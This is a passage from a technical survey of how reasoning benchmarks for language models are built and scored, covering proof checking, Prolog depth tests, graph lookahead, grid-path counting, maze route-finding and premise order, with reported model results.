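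Another option is to plant errors in human proofs, but the labels are less reliable. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) changed one line in each proof sampled from the NaturalProofs collection, for example by reversing an inequality. The models' accuracy dropped sharply on longer proofs. The models also reported errors in unedited proofs, and some of those reports may be due to noise in the collection.

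### ProofGrid: checking and writing formal proofs

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of Language Models With Formal Proofs* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2025) introduced ProofGrid, the largest set of tests of this kind. The 2026 version has 15 tasks and results for 24 models. Most of the tasks use a small language called NDL, which follows the natural deduction of logic textbooks, in which a proof makes a temporary assumption, draws conclusions from it, and then closes it. A typical line states a formula, a rule and the formulas the rule applies to, such as "B BY mp on premise-1, A", where "mp" is modus ponens, the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". A program can check every line, and the prompt fully describes the language, so a model doesn't need to have seen it before.

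The main checking task has 300 proofs, half of them wrong. The median length is 29 lines, and nine in ten have fewer than 50. A theorem prover generated 38 of the proofs, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou planted errors in some of these. Language models wrote the rest, and any errors in those are the models' own. For a wrong proof, the model being tested must give the first faulty line, the type of error and a description.

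| Model | Yes/no verdict correct | Verdict and first error correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 92% |
| o3 | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46% | 23% |

The weakest models' scores in the yes/no column look like random guessing, but DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300 proofs. This shows up in the second column, where a model gets no credit for rejecting an invalid proof for the wrong reason. A model that accepted every proof would still score 50% in that column, because half of the proofs are valid.

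Accuracy hardly depended on proof length, declining only slightly up to 50 lines for the ten best models and somewhat more for the other fourteen. This doesn't rule out compounding errors. A score of 94% on 29-line proofs corresponds to a per-line accuracy of about 99.8%, which predicts 97% at 15 lines and 90% at 50. A drop that small is hard to detect with groups of as few as 30 proofs.

Some errors were unrelated to proof length. Several rules in NDL require two formulas to be "complementary", meaning that either one is the negation of the other. GPT-5.2 sometimes rejected valid steps because it treated this relation as one-directional, but it accepted the same pattern in other proofs. A generator should therefore use the same mix of rules at every length.

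A harder version has 50 proofs of 720 to 987 lines, each with an average of about 215 temporary assumptions, many nested inside others. Arkoudas and Batzoglou planted one error in nine of the proofs and left the other 41 valid. Of the four models they tested, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 65%, GPT-5.2 64%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 48% and GPT-5.4 44%, all with a margin of error of about 13 points. Accepting every proof as valid would have scored 82%.

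Nine flawed proofs are too few to measure how well a model finds errors, and the scores mostly reflect how often it rejects valid proofs. GPT-5.4 got 48% of the yes/no verdicts right, so even if it missed all nine errors, it must have rejected about 17 of the 41 valid proofs. Fifty balanced pairs of valid and flawed proofs would have measured both how well a model finds errors and how well it recognizes valid proofs.

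The 400 problems in the writing task are fairly easy, and the shortest correct proofs that any model found had a median length of 19 lines. Scores depended heavily on how strict the checker was. Arkoudas and Batzoglou scored the answers with a strict checker and with a lenient one that repairs small slips, such as an unbalanced parenthesis or mixing up the left and right halves of an "and". Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60% with the strict checker and 94% with the lenient one, and the average gain across models was 19 points. Longer proofs offer more chances for such slips, so a curve based only on strict scores would mix notation errors with reasoning errors.

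The proof system mattered even more. In the Hilbert calculus, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 71% with lenient scoring, GPT-5.2 reached 39%, and no other model exceeded 23%, although the problems were shorter on average than those in NDL.

ProofGrid also includes the De Bruijn formulas, whose proof length is easy to set. Each formula concerns n statements arranged in a ring. If, for every pair of neighbours, their equivalence would make all n statements true, then all n are true. When n is odd, the formula is provable because true and false can't alternate around the ring, so some two neighbours must have the same truth value. The proof grows in proportion to n, and its assumptions nest more deeply as n increases. When n is even, the formula is not provable. A model can use this pattern to answer the yes/no question of provability by checking whether n is odd, so these formulas are suitable only for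 writing and checking proofs.

### ProLong: deciding at depths up to 22

Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested the deciding task at much greater depths than the early benchmarks, with a generator called ProLong. Its problems are small programs in Prolog like this one:

```
a(X,Y) :- b(Y,X), c(X).
b(X,Y) :- d(X), e(Y).
e(X) :- f(X).
c(k1).  d(k2).  f(k1).
?- a(k1,k2).
```

The first line means that a holds for X and Y if b holds for Y and X, in that order, and c holds for X. The query on the last line is whether a holds for k1 and k2, which requires b(k2,k1) and c(k1). The program lists c(k1) as a fact. Proving b(k2,k1) requires d(k2), which is also a fact, and e(k1), which follows from the fact f(k1). The longest chain uses three rules, so the depth is three. If the program listed f(k2) instead of f(k1), the query would fail.

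The generator works backwards from the query:

1. Start with a target statement and a depth N.
2. Write a rule whose conclusion is the target, with a random number of conditions.
3. Give one condition the depth N − 1, and give each of the others a random depth from 0 to N − 1.
4. Treat each condition as a new target and repeat. A condition of depth 0 becomes a fact.
5. Copy all the facts for a second set of objects and change one object in one of the copies. The same query about the second set then fails because of a single missing fact.
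6. Shuffle the rules and facts.

Every statement has only one rule that can prove it, so a solver never has to choose between rules. Al-Negheimish and colleagues generated 100 programs at each even depth from 0 to 22, each with one provable and one unprovable query. A standard Prolog interpreter confirmed the answers to all 2,400 problems, taking at most about half a second on each.

The programs grow very quickly because most rules have several conditions, each with its own subtree. These are the medians:

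| Depth | Rules | Facts | Prompt length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 133 |
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 351 |
| 10 | 95 | 268 | 2,543 |
| 16 | 666 | 1,788 | 17,059 |
| 20 | 1,820 | 4,855 | 45,870 |
| 22 | 2,424.5 | 6,381 | 62,071 |

Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested eight reasoning models from 2026. All scored almost perfectly on the shallowest problems, and most were close to the 50% chance rate beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 until depth 12, and then its accuracy dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16 and scored 67% at depth 20.

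The label "depth 20" understates the work in that last result, because a provable query at that depth requires about 1,820 rule applications, all of which must succeed. If a model either guesses or answers "unprovable" whenever it fails to complete a proof, its accuracy is (1 + p^N)/2, where p is its accuracy per step and N is the number of steps. An accuracy of 67% then means that p^N is 0.34. The per-step accuracy is about 95% if N is the depth, 20, and about 99.94% if N is the number of rule applications. The second figure describes GPT-5.5 more fairly.

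That assumption about the answers is close to what happened. As the problems got deeper, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 answered "unprovable" more and more often, and GPT-5.5 did the same to a lesser extent. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries, typically because it mistakenly treated a condition as unsupported by the program. It correctly rejected 91 of the unprovable queries, but it named the missing fact in its reasoning in only 11% of those cases.

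The Qwen3.5 models failed differently, often reaching their output limit of about 82,000 tokens before giving an answer, even at depth 10, where the prompt has only about 2,500 tokens. These truncations are weak evidence about whether the models could have finished the proof with a higher limit. Qwen3.6-27B had the same limit, and the other five models had a limit of 64,000 tokens. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used fewer than 20,000 tokens on average at every depth.

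At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly called 84 queries unprovable, but its reasoning summary identified the planted gap in only 34 of them. In 21 cases the summary wrongly gave other facts as unprovable, in 15 the argument was vague or incomplete, and in 14 there was only an answer. OpenAI doesn't release the full reasoning, so GPT-5.5 may have found the gap in some of the last two groups. The 21 cases with a wrong reason are clearer evidence that a yes/no score rewards some correct answers it shouldn't. GPT-5.5 itself sorted the cases into these groups, and the researchers checked 10% of them by hand.

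A tester can avoid most of this uncertainty by asking the model for the missing fact along with the verdict. Each unprovable query has exactly one missing fact, so a program can score the answer, and the model is very unlikely to guess the right one among thousands.

### Separating depth from prompt length

Depth and prompt length have a correlation of 0.97 in ProLong's original problems, so a statistical model can't separate their effects. When Al-Negheimish and colleagues fitted one to the four open models' results, they found a large effect of length, which accounted for nearly all of the combined effect, and no significant effect of depth. When two variables are this closely correlated, small random differences in the data can change how much of the effect is assigned to each.

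Their second set of problems, which keeps the prompt length constant, consists of 50 programs of depth 10, each with a provable and an unprovable query at depths 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. In the small program above, for example, a tester could ask about a(k1,k2) at depth 3, b(k2,k1) at depth 2 or e(k1) at depth 1. These are the average scores of the four open models:

| Depth | Original problems | Original prompt length | Same program at every depth (2,604 tokens) |
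|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 133 | 85.5% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 197 | 83.3% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 351 | 77.3% |
| 6 | 89.5% | 690 | 76.5% |
| 8 | 84.3% | 1,329 | 74.7% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 2,543 | 68.3% |

The top row shows the effect of length. A query at depth 0 only requires checking whether one fact is in the list, yet accuracy was 13.6 points lower when the list was part of a 2,604-token prompt. The last column shows the effect of depth, with accuracy falling 17.2 points at constant length. Together, the two effects account for the 29-point fall on the original problems. In the bottom row, the two designs have nearly the same prompt length and, as expected, nearly the same scores. In the statistical model fitted to the new data, both effects were significant, and that of length was somewhat larger.

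These figures are averages over four open models, one with only 4 billion parameters, and stop at depth 10. They don't show how much of GPT-5.5's decline at depth 20 is due to the 46,000-token prompt.

The last column also mixes depth with the number of relevant steps, since deeper queries use more of the program's rules. A tester can separate the two by arranging the same number of rules in different shapes. For example, 63 rules with two conditions each can form a balanced tree or a chain. In the tree, both conditions of a rule lead to further rules until the last level, which gives a depth of 6 and 64 facts. In the chain, one condition leads to the next rule and the other is a fact, which gives a depth of 63 and also 64 facts. The two prompts have the same length and both proofs need all 63 rules, so the p^N baseline predicts equal accuracy. If a model does worse on the chain, depth itself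 is the cause.

### DeepRD: choosing between routes

ProLong problems have no wrong paths. A model that writes a proof from a larger set of rules also has to choose which rule to apply, and Rameshkumar and colleagues built a generator, DeepRD, to control how hard that choice is. Each problem is a set of one-way links between points, which the generator can also write as sentences with invented words, such as "If someone is movo, they are retil."

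Each proof problem has two settings. The number of branches, B, is how many first steps are possible. The lookahead, L, is how many steps ahead a solver must search along all the routes at once to know which first step is right. Suppose Ada is movo, and the goal is to prove that Ada is tirp. The rules are movo → retil, movo → sunab, retil → okle and sunab → tirp. The solver can't tell which first step is right until it follows both one step further, so B is 2 and L is 2.

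Lookahead (L) can be much smaller than depth. If the rules form a single chain of 500 steps, there is only one possible first step, so L is 1. Asking only for the next step would test almost nothing, so the tester has to ask for the whole path.

The generator first lays out the correct route with L steps and B − 1 false routes of about the same length from the same starting point. It then attaches extra points and links, undoing any addition that would reduce the lookahead. Finally, it renumbers the points at random and discards any problem with more than one correct route or with the same structure as an earlier one. DeepRD has 2,220 problems, with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and up to 16 branches, as well as single chains of up to 1,536 steps.

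Rameshkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and, on a small subset, o3. When the models had to give the whole path between two points, accuracy eventually fell to zero, but at larger lookaheads for the reasoning models, up to about 100 to 200. When the models had to give only the next step of a proof written in sentences, the reasoning models' accuracy fell sharply at smaller lookaheads, about 16 to 32. With two or four branches, it levelled off near 1/B, where B is the number of branches.

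Accuracy levels off because the models are guessing. With two branches, a model that picks at random is right half the time at any lookahead. GPT-4o had the highest apparent accuracy on this task, probably because it guessed more often than the models that tried to work out the answer. Its answers averaged fewer than ten tokens. There were only ten problems for each combination of B and L, so one problem moves a score by ten percentage points, and the exact lookahead at which each model fails is uncertain.

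The reasoning models rarely reached their output limits and used fewer tokens on the largest problems, so those limits don't explain the collapse. On single chains, all the models were nearly perfect when the links appeared in path order, but failed on long chains when the links were shuffled.

The researchers also read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in 20 problems where it wrongly concluded that no path existed. In 15 it overlooked a link partway along the route, and in 5 it missed one of the branches at the start. Like the models tested on ProLong, it mostly failed by treating something in the prompt as missing, and its later steps were consistent with that mistake.

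## Building grid-path problems of a chosen depth

DeepRD's routes ran through invented words and numbered points. A grid provides the same kind of routes with a layout that is easy to generate, and a tester can set three different tasks on it: following a list of moves, counting the routes between two points, and finding a route to a goal. (The logic grid puzzles that Dziri and colleagues also used have no paths and are a different kind of problem.)

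| Task | Reasoning depth | Search needed |
|---|---|---|
| Following given moves | Number of moves, if each one depends on where the last one ended | None |
| Counting routes | Longest chain of additions in the table of counts | None |
| Finding a route | Number of moves on the route | More when there are more wrong turns and when they take longer to rule out |

### Following given moves

The model gets a starting cell and a list of moves and must name the final cell. On an open grid, the order of the moves doesn't matter, so a solver can count the moves in each direction and subtract instead of following the path step by step.

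Blocked cells make the order of moves matter. Suppose a 5 × 5 grid has its centre cell blocked, and a move into a blocked cell leaves the walker in place. Starting from the top left corner, "right, right, down, down" ends one cell above the centre, and "down, down, right, right" ends one cell to its left. Without the block, both lists end at the centre. A generator should therefore reject any problem where counting the moves in each direction gives the right answer.

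In *LLM-BabyBench*, Malek, Choukrani and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on a task of this type, called Predict. The model reads a description of a grid world with rooms, doors and objects, follows a list of actions such as turning left or stepping forward, and gives the final position and direction. With one to three actions, all seven models were right at least 94% of the time. With 26 or more, Kimi-K2.5 scored 93% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77%, but GPT-5.4 fell to 47% and Qwen2.5-72B to 14%. Malek and colleagues point out that a solver can ignore the layout when no action meets a blocked cell or a closed door, so some of these problems don't test whether the model can use the layout.

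In *Grid-Bench*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of task much harder by asking for the whole grid. Each problem gives a grid of about 250 cells, the rules, and a list of up to 64 events, such as moving objects, reflecting a region or recolouring a connected patch. The model has to return every cell's final value in one reply, with up to 128,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together. There are 192 problems at each list length.

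With no events, all six models copied the grid almost perfectly. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest, got 95% of grids right after one event and 13% after 64. If every event had the same chance of success, 13% after 64 events would mean about 96.9% per event, close to the measured 95%, so the p^N baseline fits the two ends of this curve fairly well.

Averaging over different kinds of events can still mislead, as it did with chained arithmetic. Across lengths from 8 to 64, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 79 of 96 problems about recolouring a connected patch, but only 17 of 96 about growing or eroding a patch by one layer. Each of these changes counts as one event, but growing a patch also changes the boundary that the next event starts from. A tester who wants comparable steps should use one kind of event, or the same mix at every length.

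### Counting routes

A walker starts at the top left point of a grid and may only move right or down. How many routes of four moves right and four moves down lead to the bottom right point?

A solver can fill in a table of counts. There is one way to reach each point on the top and left edges. Every other point can only be reached from its left or upper neighbour, so its count is the sum of those two:

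| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 35 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 35 | **70** |

The table takes 16 additions. Points on the same diagonal (from lower left to upper right) don't depend on each other, so the additions form seven layers, the widest with four, and the depth is seven. In general, a grid with a moves right and b moves down takes a × b additions and has a depth of a + b − 1.

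The table counts all the routes without listing them, so no search is needed. A model that listed them would soon run out of room, since a grid with six moves in each direction has 924 routes and one with ten in each direction has 184,756.

The open grid has a shortcut, however. Every route is an arrangement of four rights and four downs, so the number of routes is the number of ways to choose which four of the eight moves go right:

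8! / (4! × 4!) = 70.

A model that has learned this formula doesn't need the table, and one that was trained on text containing the sequence 2, 6, 20, 70, 252 may not need to calculate anything. Accuracy on open grids is therefore a poor measure of multi-step reasoning.

Blocking a point spoils the simple formula. If the centre point is blocked, its count is 0, and the same additions give a different table:

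| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | **0** | 4 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 17 |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 17 | **34** |

A model that answers 70 has counted the paths without accounting for the block. The longest chain still has seven additions, but only 13 of the original 16 additions involve two non-zero numbers.

One blocked point doesn't remove the shortcut entirely. *Points of maximal traffic on a grid with obstruction* (Gil, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the number of routes through a point is the number of routes to it multiplied by the number from it to the end. For the centre point, that is 6 × 6 = 36 of the 70 routes, so blocking it leaves 34.

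The shortcut gets longer with each blocked point. With k blocked points, a solver can go through them in order, counting the routes that reach each one without touching an earlier one, and then do the same for the goal. This takes up to k(k + 1)/2 products. On a grid with ten moves each way, the table takes 100 additions, and the shortcut needs about as many products once 14 of the 121 points are blocked. Blocking at least 14 scattered points therefore makes the table the easier method.

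These are the steps for a generator:

1. Choose the number of moves right and down, and the number of blocked points.
2. Place the blocked points at random, away from the start and the goal.
3. Fill in the table with a program and save every count.
4. Reject the problem if the answer is 0, or if removing any one blocked point leaves the answer unchanged.
5. Record the number of additions with two non-zero inputs and the longest chain of them.

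Changing the shape of the grid can change the depth without changing the number of steps. A grid of six moves by six and one of two moves by eighteen both take 36 additions, but their depths are 11 and 19. As with the tree and the chain of rules, a lower score on the long, narrow grid would suggest that depth itself matters. The blocked points should be equally dense in both grids, and the path counts should have similar numbers of digits.

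### Finding a route: seqBench

The side length of a maze's grid is a poor measure of its depth. *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models* (2026) describes 10 × 10 mazes with a single route between any two cells and randomly chosen endpoints. The routes averaged 26 moves, with a standard deviation of 15. A curve of accuracy against side length would therefore mix short and long problems at every point.

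Ramezanali and colleagues avoid this in seqBench, published in September 2025, by measuring each route after generating the maze. The goal is to reach a person in another room, and some of the doors on the way are locked. The generator works backwards from the goal:

1. Build a maze in which exactly one route connects any two rooms.
2. Pick a random goal room and call it the current room.
3. Pick a random room that is reachable from the current room without passing a locked door, and put a key there.
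4. Lock a random door on the route between these two rooms, so that the new key opens it.
5. Make the key's room the current room, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are enough keys.
6. Start the agent in the last current room.
7. Write the maze out as sentences, such as "Key 5 is in room E4", and record the length of the solution.

Working backwards guarantees that the agent can get each key before it needs it. In an example with four rooms, A1, A2 and A3 are in a row, B2 is attached to A2, and the goal is A3. The generator puts key 1 in B2 and locks the door between A2 and A3. It then puts key 2 in A1 and locks the door between A2 and B2. The agent starts in A1 and has to pick up key 2, unlock B2, fetch key 1, go back to A2 and unlock A3.

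A3 is only two rooms from the start, but the solution takes four moves. In seqBench's format, the solution has 12 entries because it also lists the start, the final rescue, and each time the agent picks up a key, uses a key or unlocks a door. The recorded length counts all these actions, so each key adds three actions, plus the moves for any detour.

For their main test, Ramezanali and colleagues used 40 × 40 mazes with two keys and no distracting facts. They drew 40 problems at each length and ran each one five times at temperature 1.0, with the output limit set to each model's maximum. An answer counted as correct only if the whole list of actions matched the solution.

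The fixed grid also helps control prompt length. A 40 × 40 maze with a single route between any two rooms always has 1,599 connections. If the prompt lists them all, it is about as long for a 10-action solution as for a 100-action one. ProLong's original problems do not control prompt length in this way.

Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with length for every model. The decay lengths of 85.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.6 for Llama-3.2-3B correspond to per-action accuracies of about 98.8% and 54%. On a 100-action problem, the fitted curve gives Gemini 2.5 Flash a 31% chance of success. In an appendix, Ramezanali and colleagues added GPT-5, which came out as they were finishing the paper, and OpenAI's open models of 20 and 120 billion parameters. All three showed the same kind of decline.

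The exponential may not fit the shorter problems well. On the fitted curve, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy falls from 63% for solutions of 40 actions to 50% for solutions of 60. In a separate sample of 100 problems in that range, also with two keys and no distracting facts, the model scored over 70%. Accuracy may stay high at first and then drop faster, but the two samples may also have differed in difficulty.

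Ramezanali and colleagues ran two further tests on problems of 40 to 60 actions, to change one factor while keeping the length similar. In one, they increased the number of locked doors. Success rates fell for all models, notably for Gemini 2.5 Flash between zero and five doors, and the models tended to write more. More doors mean more backtracking, but they also change the mix of steps. With five doors, at least 15 of the actions involve keys and locks. These actions may be harder than moves, which could explain part of the drop.

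The other test increased the number of distracting facts until it matched the number of real ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from over 70% to about 20%, while the length of its replies hardly changed. The distracting facts could describe nonexistent connections or misleading neighbours. If a prompt states that a nonexistent open door connects two rooms, a model that uses the door has read the prompt correctly but still gets the problem wrong. Some of the drop may therefore come from contradictions in the prompt. Safer distractors are true statements about a part of the building that the agent can't reach.

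The models mostly left out necessary actions, such as the detour to fetch a key, and rarely invented rooms or doors. They also made their first mistake earlier in longer problems, so an error at step 5 was more likely in an 80-step problem than in a 20-step one. Ramezanali and colleagues conclude that the expected difficulty of the whole problem affects the model from the start. The earlier mistakes may instead come from detours, which are often what makes a solution long. A model that skips an early detour makes its first mistake there, however well it handles single steps.

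### Search against execution

Ramezanali and colleagues describe the search in seqBench as minimal because the maze has only one route. But the model isn't told which door leads to it and has to rule out the dead ends. It could fail on a long route by choosing the wrong way or by losing track of its position.

Malek and colleagues separated the two by comparing Predict with Plan, a task in which the model writes a list of actions that takes it to a red ball. The prompt describes the whole grid, including the coordinates of every object, and a program runs the actions to check whether they reach the ball. There are 320 problems, with three attempts each, on grids from 8 × 8 to 32 × 32. The depth of each problem is the length of a near-optimal solution from OmniBot, a solver program that also has access to the whole grid.

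| Model | Predict, 26 or more actions | Plan, up to 10 actions | Plan, 21–30 actions | Plan, over 30 actions | 50% horizon on Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 93% | 88.2% | 59.6% | 36.4% | about 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77% | 99.7% | 48.1% | 22.2% | about 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 98.3% | 45.4% | 13.1% | about 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 61.4% | 8.2% | 6.1% | about 9 |

All four models followed long lists of actions more reliably than they wrote them, which suggests that finding the route was the main difficulty. The comparison is inexact because the two tasks use different levels. A tester can fix this by generating one set of grids, asking the model for a route on each, and then giving it the solver's route for the same grid as a list of moves to follow. The difference between the two scores is the accuracy lost to search at that length.

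Success rates also fell as the grids got larger, but the routes that worked stayed efficient. Malek and colleagues measure efficiency as the length of OmniBot's solution divided by the length of the model's, counting only successful attempts.

| Grid | Claude Opus 4.6: success (efficiency) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi-K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 99.6% (0.96) | 97.1% (0.96) | 89.2% (0.89) | 51.7% (0.91) |
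| 16 × 16 | 78.8% (0.97) | 71.7% (0.96) | 77.9% (0.90) | 27.5% (0.83) |
| 24 × 24 | 69.6% (0.96) | 64.2% (0.93) | 70.8% (0.91) | 24.6% (0.87) |
| 32 × 32 | 60.8% (0.93) | 50.8% (0.93) | 61.7% (0.93) | 22.5% (0.88) |

Malek and colleagues argue that a fixed-budget search would get gradually less efficient on larger grids, so these models must be doing something else. The results alone don't establish this. A breadth-first search, which explores all cells one step away, then two steps, and so on, always finds a shortest route if it finishes. If it used up its budget on large grids, its success rate would fall but its efficiency would stay perfect.

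The written reasoning is better evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked out how far away the ball was and proposed an L-shaped route. They checked the list of objects for anything in the way and, if they found something, shifted the route by a row or column and checked again. Such a route is close to optimal when it works, but on some grids no route of this shape exists. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 99% of the problems that needed a detour of at most three actions and 5% of those that needed 17 or more. Near-direct routes were enough on 79% of the smallest grids and only 32% of the largest, so this method can solve a smaller share of the problems on larger grids.

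A larger grid isn't harder in itself. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 48.3% of the time with 120 obstacles on a 24 × 24 grid, but 80.0% of the time with the same number spread over a 32 × 32 grid. A generator for route-finding problems should therefore record the required detour as well as the route length, and ideally vary one while keeping the other fixed.

Output limits may account for some of the failures. Kimi-K2.5 returned no answer on 28 of its 240 attempts on the largest grids, and Malek and colleagues counted these as wrong. Its success rate was 61.7% overall and about 70% among the attempts with an answer. Malek and colleagues also left the models' extended reasoning at its default setting, so a larger reasoning budget might extend the horizons. Search uses up that budget quickly. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), models solved mazes shown as pictures by turning them into text and listing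 paths step by step, and gave up when the path was too long for their token limit.

Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, studied search one junction at a time. They generated 1,050 single-route mazes, from 3 × 3 to 30 × 30, and tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, all older models. When the models had to write the whole route at once, all three had close to zero accuracy by 10 × 10. The researchers also asked the models multiple-choice questions about single junctions in the same mazes, such as which branch leads to the goal.

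| Maze | Right branch, junction asked about on its own | Right branch, within a full route |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 52% | 43% |
| 10 × 10 | 48% | 30% |
| 30 × 30 | 40% | 12% |

A 10 × 10 route passes about 5.5 junctions, and 0.48^5.5 is about 2%, which matches the measured success rate. Independent errors at the junctions could therefore explain most of the collapse. Jiang and colleagues argue that they don't explain all of it, because the models also chose worse within a route than on isolated questions, and the gap grew with maze size. The scoring could account for part of this gap. After a wrong turn in a single-route maze, the only correct choice is to go back, which the models almost never did. If the score includes junctions they reached after a wrong turn, one mistake lowers it several times.

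They also had a program follow the corridors and back out of dead ends, and asked the model to choose a direction only at junctions. GPT-4o's success on 7 × 7 mazes rose from 2% to 94%. The program did much of the search, since any walker that backs out of dead ends will eventually find the goal in such a maze. GPT-4o needed about 16 decisions per maze, although the route passes only four or five junctions.

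Success also depends on how the prompt describes the maze. On the smallest mazes, Jiang and colleagues measured average success rates of 34% with a list of the open cells' coordinates, 27% with a description in words, 15% with a map drawn in characters and 7% with an image. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on mazes from 5 × 5 to 9 × 9. With step-by-step reasoning, three of four models did substantially better when the prompt listed which cells connect than when it drew the grid. A list of connections is therefore the better default for measuring reasoning rather than the ability to read a picture.

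Mazes with a single route are easier to score than mazes with several correct routes. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) used Maze-Hard, a set of 30 × 30 mazes that asks for a shortest path. A network with only 1.8 million parameters, trained on such mazes and combined with a search procedure, solved 99.8%. Each maze can have many shortest paths, so a scorer should follow the model's route through the maze and compare its length with the optimum, rather than match it against one stored answer.

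Mazes in which the model moves one step at a time need a different chance baseline, which is the success rate of a program that moves at random, measured at each maze size. Such a program can reach a nearby goal by luck. In *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026), a model gets a short text observation after each move and has a limited number of steps. On mazes of 5 × 4 and larger, none of the four smaller models did better than the random program.

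## Writing the prompt: order of facts and solved examples

The generator outputs each problem as data, which the tester then writes out as a prompt. The order of the facts in the prompt and the choice of solved examples, if any, before the question can each shift the whole accuracy-by-depth curve.

### Why order can matter

In logic, the order of the premises makes no difference to what follows from them. Suppose A is true, the question is whether E is true, and there are four rules. Here they are in three orders:

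| Forward | Shuffled | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| If A then B | If C then D | If D then E |
| If B then C | If A then B | If C then D |
| If C then D | If D then E | If B then C |
| If D then E | If B then C | If A then B |

A solver that starts from A and reads down the list, using each rule as soon as its condition holds, needs one pass through the forward list, two through the shuffled list and four through the reversed one. A solver that works backward from E, looking for whatever would prove it, needs four, three and one passes, respectively.

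A language model doesn't have to reread the list like this, because it can look up any earlier part of the prompt while it writes. But it processes text from left to right, so what it works out about a rule while reading can depend only on what came before it. In the forward list, the next rule the proof needs always comes right after the last one. In the shuffled list, the model has to find the right rule among all the others at every step, and longer problems have more rules to search.

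The forward list also has a weakness as a test because it ends with the answer. A model asked what finally follows from A could copy the last letter without reasoning.

### The original experiment

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, measured the effect on four models of the time. Their problems used invented words, as in "If kere and riff, then tess", and took 4 to 12 rules to solve, with 200 problems for each number of rules. They presented each problem with its rules in five different orders and with 0, 5 or 10 irrelevant rules mixed in, for a total of 27,000 prompts. The conclusion was always provable, and an answer counted only if every step of the written proof was valid, so models could not score by guessing. The prompts contained no solved examples.

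The five orders differ in Kendall's τ, a measure of how far a list departs from the forward order. It is the share of pairs of rules that are in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The forward list has a τ of 1 and the reversed list −1. The shuffled list above has three of its six pairs in the right order, so its τ is 0. These are GPT-4-turbo's scores, where "shuffled" is the average for τ = 0.5, 0 and −0.5:

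| Rules needed | Irrelevant rules | Forward | Shuffled | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 0 | 99.0% | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| 12 | 0 | 96.5% | 80.8% | 84.0% |
| 12 | 5 | 80.5% | 57.2% | 72.5% |
| 12 | 10 | 57.5% | 40.0% | 46.5% |

The order of the rules made no difference when there were four, but with twelve, shuffling them lowered the score by about 16 points. Adding irrelevant rules made the relative drop larger. The shuffled score was 84% of the forward-order score with no irrelevant rules and 70% with ten.

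In forward order, the p^N baseline predicts 97.0% at 12 rules from the 99.0% score at 4, and the measured score was 96.5%. In shuffled order, it predicts 96.4% from 98.8%, but the measured score was 80.8%. The close match in forward order may be partly luck, since 99.0% means only two failures in 200 problems, but the gap in shuffled order is too large to be luck. When the rules are shuffled, each step gets harder as the list gets longer, which a fixed drop in per-step accuracy alone would not explain.

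The weaker models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-3.5-turbo, lost more accuracy, in some cases falling from over 65% to below 25%. All four models did best with the rules in forward order. GPT-4-turbo generally did better with reversed rules than with shuffled ones, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the model working backwards from the conclusion. PaLM 2-L generally did worst with reversed rules.

The models tended to use the rules in the order listed, and if the next rule didn't apply yet, they often made up the fact it needed. On problems with 12 rules and no irrelevant ones, invented facts made 1.5% of GPT-4-turbo's proofs wrong in forward order and 10% to 12.5% in the other orders. GPT-3.5-turbo more often answered wrongly that no proof existed, doing so in at least half of the shuffled problems.

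A control experiment suggests that the order of the relevant rules matters more than their place in the prompt. With 12 relevant and 10 irrelevant rules, PaLM 2-L scored 35% to 36.5% when the relevant rules were in forward order, whether they came at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. It scored 16% to 19.5% when they were shuffled. These prompts had at most 300 tokens, so the result may not hold for long ones.

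Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences in 220 school maths problems, and GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. This drop overstates the effect of a typical reordering, because they searched for an order that made a model fail and used it if the correct answer stayed the same.

### When shuffling makes little difference

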